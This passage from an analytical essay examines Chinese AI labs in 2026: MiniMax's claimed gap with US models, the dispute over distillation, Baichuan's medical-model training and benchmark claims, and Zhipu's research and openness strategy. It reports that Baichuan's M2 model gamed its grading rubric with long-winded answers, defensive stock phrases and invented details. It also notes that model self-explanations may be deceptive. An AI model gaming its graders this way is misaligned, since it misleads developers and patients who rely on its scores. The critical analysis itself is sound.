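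One published figure looks similar. 汤 (2026), in *MiniMax创始人罕见访谈* ("A rare interview with MiniMax's founder"), quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026. The best American model had a score of 1,503 on Arena and the best Chinese one 1,464. But percentages of such scores mean very little. The scale has no natural zero, and adding 1,000 points to every model would shrink the percentage without changing anything about the models. Only the difference matters. On the standard formula for these ratings, a lead of d points gives the stronger model a chance of winning each comparison of

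P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With d = 39, that is about 56%, so people preferred the American model's answer a little more often than the Chinese one's. The result is weak evidence of how the models compare on long, difficult work, where small differences add up. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another is 5% worse, at about 94%. On a 50-step job with no chance to correct mistakes, the better model succeeds about 60% of the time and the other about 5%. Real agents can often fix their errors, so the gap would be smaller, but a customer might still reasonably pay far more for the better model.

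That would help explain how a 5% lead could come with 100 times the revenue. Yang suggested another explanation to Overseas Unicorn in 2024, a "superstar premium" that makes the best model far more popular than one that is almost as good. American companies also have famous products and customers who can afford to pay more.

Measuring the gap in months avoids some of these problems, but the amount of progress made in a month can vary. thezvi remarks that the months are "denser now", meaning that the leading labs make more progress in each one. METR's finding that OpenAI's pre-training has sped up since early 2026 supports his view. A six-month gap may therefore represent more progress than it did in 2024.

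Yan was more cautious when he spoke to Burns again for Scottish Mortgage's podcast in November 2026. The trust had bought shares in MiniMax's listing, so its investors would gain if MiniMax succeeded. 字母榜 (2026), in *闫俊杰最新访谈* ("Yan Junjie's latest interview"), reports that Yan gave no new percentage and said the last 5% might be much harder than the first 95%. He thought Chinese and American models had improved at roughly the same speed over the past three years. If so, MiniMax needs to go faster to catch up, and he hopes to do this by building a post-training system that could one day be the world's largest. 东方财富网's *闫俊杰：MiniMax已成为追求智能前沿的AI原生基建公司* (2026) ("Yan Junjie: MiniMax has become an AI-native infrastructure company pursuing the frontier of intelligence") reports that he said on 6 December that MiniMax's M4 had scored only 50 in its internal evaluation.

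Yan attributes the small gap to a shortage of chips, which he says has made Chinese engineers better. He says the US is building closed systems with huge amounts of capital, while China is building an efficient system in which companies learn from one another. This is at least partly right. 汤 describes how DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot have each found different ways to avoid unnecessary calculation, and because much of this work is public, the others can use it. But Yan also says that a lack of computing power still holds MiniMax back.

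### The dispute over distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running campaigns to "illicitly extract Claude's capabilities to improve their own models". The accusation concerned distillation, which 01.AI planned to use with Alibaba's agreement. Anthropic accepts that distillation can be legitimate but objects to rivals using it to gain abilities much faster and more cheaply than they could develop them. OpenAI has made similar accusations, and the Chinese government calls them groundless.

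If Anthropic is right, Yan's comparison needs correcting, because MiniMax would have saved money partly by relying on work Anthropic had already paid for. The 5% would then measure how closely a company can follow a leader rather than how well it could do alone. thezvi considers K3 "somewhat distilled". He also thinks K3 lags more in pre-training than in later training, which is consistent with distillation because a model's answers are most useful for teaching another model how to behave, a step that comes after pre-training. But a company with good researchers and too few chips could show the same pattern.

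Chinese labs can point out that Americans also build on their work. O'Brien notes that Anysphere, the San Francisco maker of the programming tool Cursor, has acknowledged basing one of its top products on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. SpaceX was planning to buy Cursor for $60 billion, about twice the valuation Moonshot hoped for that July.

This is a rather weak defence against Anthropic's complaint. Moonshot published K2.5 so that others could build on it, while Anthropic sells access to Claude on terms that forbid customers to train competing models with it. A better reply is that American labs trained on vast numbers of books and web pages without asking the authors, so it is awkward for them to object when somebody learns from their models. That shows inconsistency, but it wouldn't excuse a lab that broke a contract.

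Cursor's case is more interesting as evidence about the business of open models. Moonshot got a famous user and proof that its model was good enough for demanding programmers. But a large share of the money went to the company that built the product, as one would expect from Yang's 2024 argument about scattered users.

### Whether Chinese openness will last

In June 2026, 36Kr carried an article arguing that Chinese companies will not stay open. So far the two founders' companies have stayed open. Moonshot released K3 the following month, and in November Yan told Burns that MiniMax intended to remain open until it reached AGI.

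Still, the business reasons for openness apply mainly to companies that are behind. A trailing lab gains users and outside developers by giving its model away and loses little, because customers who want the best model would have gone elsewhere, whereas a leading lab would give up sales. MiniMax's shares lost nearly 90% of their value between March and November, and its shareholders may also grow impatient with free downloads well before the company catches up.

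Yan's promise also depends on what he means by AGI. He told Luo that AGI must take in and produce several kinds of media, and MiniMax is already merging its language and video models. If he interprets that definition loosely, he could say quite soon that he has kept the promise.

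## 2026: Wang Xiaochuan leaves the general race and Tang Jie commits to it

On 23 May 2026, Intelligent Emergence published an interview in which Wang Xiaochuan explained why Baichuan now works only on medicine. The desk later obtained an 11 July letter in which Tang Jie told Zhipu's staff that for two years the company would put research towards AGI ahead of quick revenue.

### How Baichuan became a medical company

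According to Turing Post, Baichuan initially released 12 large models in a year and aimed them at finance and education as well as health care. In August 2024 it announced that it was "all in" on health care and signed an agreement with Beijing Children's Hospital. Wang predicted that within three years the two could build an AI paediatrician as expert as a chief physician at a top hospital, which he compared to creating a million such doctors.

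In practice, Baichuan kept other work going for several more months. In April 2025, Wang cut the company back to medicine alone, with at most 300 staff. It reduced its work for financial companies and stopped pre-training giant general-purpose models.

Investors and departing colleagues objected to the turn to medicine, and the interview gives Wang's side of the dispute, which he won. Investors who bought in during the July 2024 funding round, which valued Baichuan at about $2.8 billion, expected a general AI company and ended up with part of a smaller medical one. By July 2026 Wang was the only member of the original leadership still running Baichuan. Press reports attribute several of the departures to the turn to medicine, but Baichuan has not publicly explained each of them.

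Wang said in January 2026 that Baichuan still had around 3 billion yuan in cash and might go public in 2027. That is a little over $400 million, or 10 million yuan for each of 300 employees, which is enough to pay them for years. The total is also less than half of what Kai-Fu Lee guessed GPT-5 would cost to train.

Wang told 36Kr that AGI is a sound grand narrative with a bubble in it. Both can be true, because a technology can arrive as promised and still ruin most of its investors. But Wang has misjudged the pace before. In 2024 he expected machines to write and run code on their own in five to ten years. In January 2026 Yao Shunyu, a researcher at Tencent, said that Claude had already written 95% of the code for Anthropic's Claude project, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Programming is also the field Zhipu was betting on.

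### Training a model to ask questions

Wang's main technical idea is that a medical model should learn how to question patients. Doctors help build the reward that scores a line of questioning, instead of writing answers for the model to copy. This makes sense because patients often leave out the important fact. A model that copies good answers learns what a doctor concludes from the facts, but not which fact to ask for next.

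Dou, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, describe how Baichuan did this with the model before its current one, M4. M3 interviews a patient played by another language model. A third model then goes through a list of rules, such as "asked about chest pain", and decides whether each one applies. Every rule has a weight w between −10 and 10, with negative weights for faults. If a is 1 for a rule that applies and 0 for one that doesn't, and N is the sum of all the negative weights, the reward is

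R = (Σ w·a − N) / Σ |w|

which always falls between 0 and 1. Suppose there are three rules: 10 points for asking about chest pain, 5 for asking about medicines and −5 for false reassurance. A model that asks about chest pain but then falsely reassures the patient gets (10 − 5 + 5) / 20 = 0.5. If it also asks about medicines, it gets 0.75.

A single score for a long conversation doesn't show which question was bad, so Baichuan multiplies the score by a penalty at each exchange where the model made a mistake, about 0.1 for repeating itself and about 0.9 for stiff phrasing. It compares the result with the average unpenalised score of several attempts at the same consultation. If one attempt scores 0.8 and the average is 0.7, most of its exchanges count as slightly better than average. A repeated question scores only 0.08, so training discourages that question without discouraging the rest of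 the consultation.

Human experts play a smaller part than Wang's description might suggest, at least in M3's training on medical advice. An AI agent looks for answers that scored well despite a hidden fault and drafts new rules against them. The experts check these drafts but don't write rules from scratch. Baichuan added this step because its previous model, M2, had learned to earn high scores with long-winded answers, defensive stock phrases and invented details.

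The simulated patients are also easier to interview than many real ones. Baichuan found that its simulator became unstable when it played patients who took the initiative, so the company made the patients passive and added a scripted interruption to a quarter of the consultations. A worried parent with a screaming child may be harder to manage than these simulated patients.

*Baichuan-M4* (Yang, Dou, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer model earns a bonus for a short consultation only if the medical quality is high enough, so it can't gain by skipping questions. M4 also keeps long-term patient records and searches medical literature. Baichuan calls it "clinical-grade", meaning ready for use under a doctor's supervision, and tells users not to rely on it for final diagnoses or prescriptions. A model that needs this supervision is still far from a million chief physicians, and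 Wang's three years end in August 2027.

Baichuan's M4 is closed, whereas anyone can download M3. The company's first models were open-weight, but it has mixed open and closed models almost from the start. Li reported in *Baichuan Intelligence releases third large model* that the company was testing Baichuan-53B, a model for business customers, within four months of starting work. Wang said at the time that the US had clearly embraced open models and that China's direction was uncertain. By January 2026 Tang was describing American models as mostly closed.

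Keeping M4 closed makes business sense for a company that sells access to medical models. It also makes M4 harder for outsiders to examine, so they have to rely more on evidence from Wang and Baichuan.

### Wang's evidence

Wang's most striking claim is that the AI paediatrician agrees with expert consultations at Beijing Children's Hospital 95% of the time. No published study seems to support this figure. China Daily (2025) described the system's first case and reported that its recommendations "closely aligned" with those of the expert panel, but gave no percentage.

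A figure like this means little without the number of cases. If the hospital compared 20 cases and the system agreed in 19, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to almost 100%. The definition of agreement also matters, since recommending the same scan is easier than recognising the same rare disease. And the experts are sometimes wrong, so a system better than them would not score 100%.

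A more basic problem for Wang is that, in the case China Daily described, engineers typed in patient complaints and medical records that people had already collected. Even a well-documented 95% would therefore be poor evidence of the skill Baichuan has worked hardest to train.

Xinhua reported in March 2025 that the developer planned to install the system in more than 150 county hospitals in Hebei province. These hospitals would be a much better place to test it, because they cannot easily assemble a panel of experts. Researchers could compare children's outcomes in hospitals that received the system early with outcomes in hospitals still waiting for it.

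Wang also offered a rule of thumb that two points of better questioning yield one point of diagnostic accuracy. The rule doesn't appear in the main text of the M3 or M4 paper. Baichuan could test it with its benchmark, ScanBench, which takes a model through 303 cases and scores the questioning, the choice of tests and the diagnosis separately. M3 scored 74.9 for questioning, 12.4 points more than GPT-5.2, which by Wang's rule should add about six points of diagnostic accuracy. But a model that asks better questions may also diagnose better for other reasons. To isolate the effect of questioning, Baichuan could collect notes from several questioners and have the same model make a diagnosis from each set.

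On the same benchmark, M3 beat hospital doctors with at least five years' experience by more than 20 points on questioning. The score can understate a doctor's skill, because ScanBench checks how many of roughly 29 items per case the questioner covers, and a good doctor may skip an item whose answer wouldn't change the treatment. ScanBench also can't support the children's hospital figure, because none of its 12 departments is paediatrics.

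The lead on HealthBench has a better source than the other two claims. OpenAI built this test of 5,000 realistic medical conversations with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) notes that no model scored above 32 on the hardest part when the test was released. M3 reached 44.4, 2.4 points ahead of GPT-5.2. M4 then led the newer GPT-5.5 by 15.9 points.

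That is a big lead, but Baichuan measured it itself. Its training also closely resembles the test, since HealthBench too scores answers against a list of criteria worth between −10 and 10 points. Such training can raise a model's score partly by teaching it more medicine and partly by teaching it how answers are graded. M2's tricks suggest that the second effect can be large. Even a high score earned without tricks shows only that the answers meet doctors' criteria. Showing that patients recover sooner would take a clinical trial.

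In its figures for false statements, Baichuan counts each claim that its checker refutes as one error and each claim that the checker can't settle as half an error. That gives 2.45 + 2.07/2 ≈ 3.5% for M3 and 2.37 + 2.78/2 ≈ 3.8% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 had slightly fewer refuted claims, so M3 came out ahead only because it made fewer claims that the checker couldn't settle.

OpenAI also has a test, *HealthBench Professional*, based on doctors' own conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI chose the examples partly because they were difficult for its own models, so a rival's lead on this test would be less impressive.

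### Zhipu's objection to specialised models

Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, doubts that separate medical models have much of a future. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, he argues that a company with specialist data can add it to the training of a general model, which then often beats a specialised one. He says people increasingly regard the case for specialised models as "something of a false proposition".

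Wang can reasonably cite M4's HealthBench score in reply, but that reply may not hold for long. Much of what Baichuan has added is a way of rewarding the model for asking good questions, and OpenAI or Zhipu could use similar rewards on a general model. Wang's best protection may be that both companies have many other priorities.

Baichuan also depends on other companies' general models. It used GPT-5 to pick out the factual claims in medical answers and then trained a small model to imitate it. M3 has 235 billion parameters, the same number as one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which suggests that Baichuan started from Alibaba's pre-trained model.

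### Tang's test and his three peaks

Tang's test for AGI is whether AI can produce original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. This is a much higher bar than a common view Zhang mentions, which counts AI as AGI once it reaches average human ability across a wide range of tasks. Zhipu's two leading figures could therefore disagree about whether the same system had met the company's goal.

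The test is hard to pass by accident, but it would be slow to apply. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, and astronomers did not confirm its prediction about the bending of starlight until 1919. Someone would also have to decide how much of the discovery came from the machine and how much from the people who gave it the problem.

The letter sets out three "peaks" on the way: very long tasks, groups of agents that work autonomously, and self-improvement. They fit the test fairly well, since general relativity took Einstein eight years and he needed mathematical help from his friend Marcel Grossmann. Self-improvement is a different kind of goal, because an AI that could improve itself would also get better at the other two.

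Tang had discussed some of this publicly on 10 January, two days after Zhipu's listing, at AGI-Next, a Beijing meeting that Zhipu held with Tsinghua University. He said an AI able to complete long tasks would have achieved an occupation. He also said what a person knows hardly counts as knowledge until it enters humanity's common record, which may be why his test requires a discovery rather than a skill. He thought machines might one day become conscious.

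He was more pessimistic about the competition than one would guess from the letter. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said the gap with the US "might still be widening" and that Chinese labs released open models partly to make themselves feel good. A few weeks earlier, Yan Junjie had put the American lead at about 5%. At the same meeting where Tang spoke, Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave a Chinese company a 20% chance of leading the world in three to five years, and called that estimate very optimistic.

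The two documents are still consistent, because a lab that thinks it is falling behind has good reason to look for a new method instead of copying the leader's. Tang accepted that simply making models bigger improves them, but he called it the "dumbest way" to do so and warned that a company could spend one or two billion on it and get very little back. He was sure that a new approach would appear in 2026 and hoped that Zhipu would find it.

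### Coding and the cost of waiting

Much of Zhipu's recent progress has come from its work on programming. GLM-4.5, released in July 2025, combined reasoning, coding and agent abilities. When users asked it to build a whole game in the style of Plants vs. Zombies from one prompt, the result was full of bugs. In response, Zhipu collected many programming environments where the model could test its code, and rewarded the model when the code worked.

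Zhipu has an easier job than Baichuan here. A computer can check in seconds whether a program passes a test, but there is no such test for whether a medical question is good, so Baichuan needs experts and language models to judge it.

Yao explained at AGI-Next why it pays to be the best at such work. Suppose an employee on $200,000 a year has ten tasks a day, and a strong model does eight or nine of them correctly while a weaker one does five or six. The employee doesn't know which tasks the weaker model got wrong, so all ten need checking. Many companies will pay much more for the stronger model. If Yao is right and Zhipu's research succeeds, two years of research could earn the company more than two years of selling a second-rate product.

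Putting research first is also less of a change for Zhipu than the letter suggests. In its listing prospectus, Zhipu reported revenue of about 312 million yuan for 2024 and research spending of about 2.2 billion, seven times as much. At the offer price the company was worth roughly HK$51 billion, or about 150 times that revenue, so its shareholders were already counting on future growth. They may still have wanted reassurance in July. Large investors in a Hong Kong listing usually promise not to sell for six months, and Tang wrote his letter six months and three days after Zhipu listed.

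Zhipu's main sacrifice may be in how it uses its chips. Lin said that meeting existing commitments used up the vast majority of his team's computing power, while American labs put a huge amount of theirs into the next generation of research. If Zhipu is in the same position, putting research first means serving fewer customers or making them wait. Investors would learn more from the share of chips Zhipu reserves for research than from its total research budget.

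### Safety through openness

The safety part of Tang's letter is much more ambitious than anything Zhang said in 2024, when he called fears of AI ruling humanity premature. Tang wants Zhipu to build values into the model itself. He also claims that safety comes from openness, and he promises tens of billions for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model and why it gives a particular answer.

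The sum is hard to believe. If Tang means yuan, even 10 billion would be more than four times what Zhipu spent on research in 2024. He may be counting on money that Zhipu has yet to raise, spreading the cost over many years, or including research that Zhipu would do anyway.

There is no clear public sign yet that the spending has begun. Zhipu does not appear to have announced a budget, a team or a timetable for it. Its accounts for the first half of 2026 end eleven days before the letter, so they can't show whether the spending has started, and the full-year accounts are not due until about March 2027. Zhipu has continued to develop models, however. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) dates GLM-5.3 to 18 August.

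At AGI-Next, Tang said he wanted machines to explain their own behaviour, including why they produced something and what their goals were. This sounds similar to interpretability but is different. A model's explanation of itself may be wrong, or even deceptive, and interpretability is valuable because it gives researchers a way to check. Tang hardly mentions safety in the remarks ChinaTalk published, but its editors cut the transcript by half, so he may have said more.

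Tang's claim about openness is the most important of the three because Zhipu already acts on it. The company released GLM-5.2, its strongest model when he wrote, under a licence without restrictions, so other companies may sell modified versions.

There is a good argument for doing this. Interpretability researchers need a model's parameters, which they can get for a closed model only with the company's permission. An open release lets thousands of people look for dangerous behaviour, including people eager to find fault with Zhipu. Hospitals and governments can test the exact model they will use and keep it on their own computers. Openness also prevents a few companies from controlling the technology, and many people consider such control dangerous in itself. Criminals would ignore any restrictions in the licence, so the restrictions would mostly burden honest users.

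But publishing a model's parameters undermines Tang's first promise, because anyone with modest computing power can then train the model further and weaken or remove any values Zhipu builds in. Zhipu can't see who is doing this or cut them off. When researchers find a fault in a closed model, its maker can correct it for every user, but copies of GLM-5.2 will stay in circulation as long as people keep them. Stricter licence terms would not solve this problem, because it comes from releasing the parameters at all.

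The argument for openness may well be stronger for today's models, particularly where a criminal could get similar help elsewhere, but it weakens as Zhipu climbs Tang's peaks. A group of agents that can work for weeks without supervision would be far more useful to a criminal than a chatbot, and nobody could recall a self-improving model after its release. Moonshot has at least hinted that it might keep a dangerous model closed. Zhipu could keep most of the benefits of outside scrutiny by giving independent researchers the parameters some months before everyone else and agreeing in advance which findings would stop the release.
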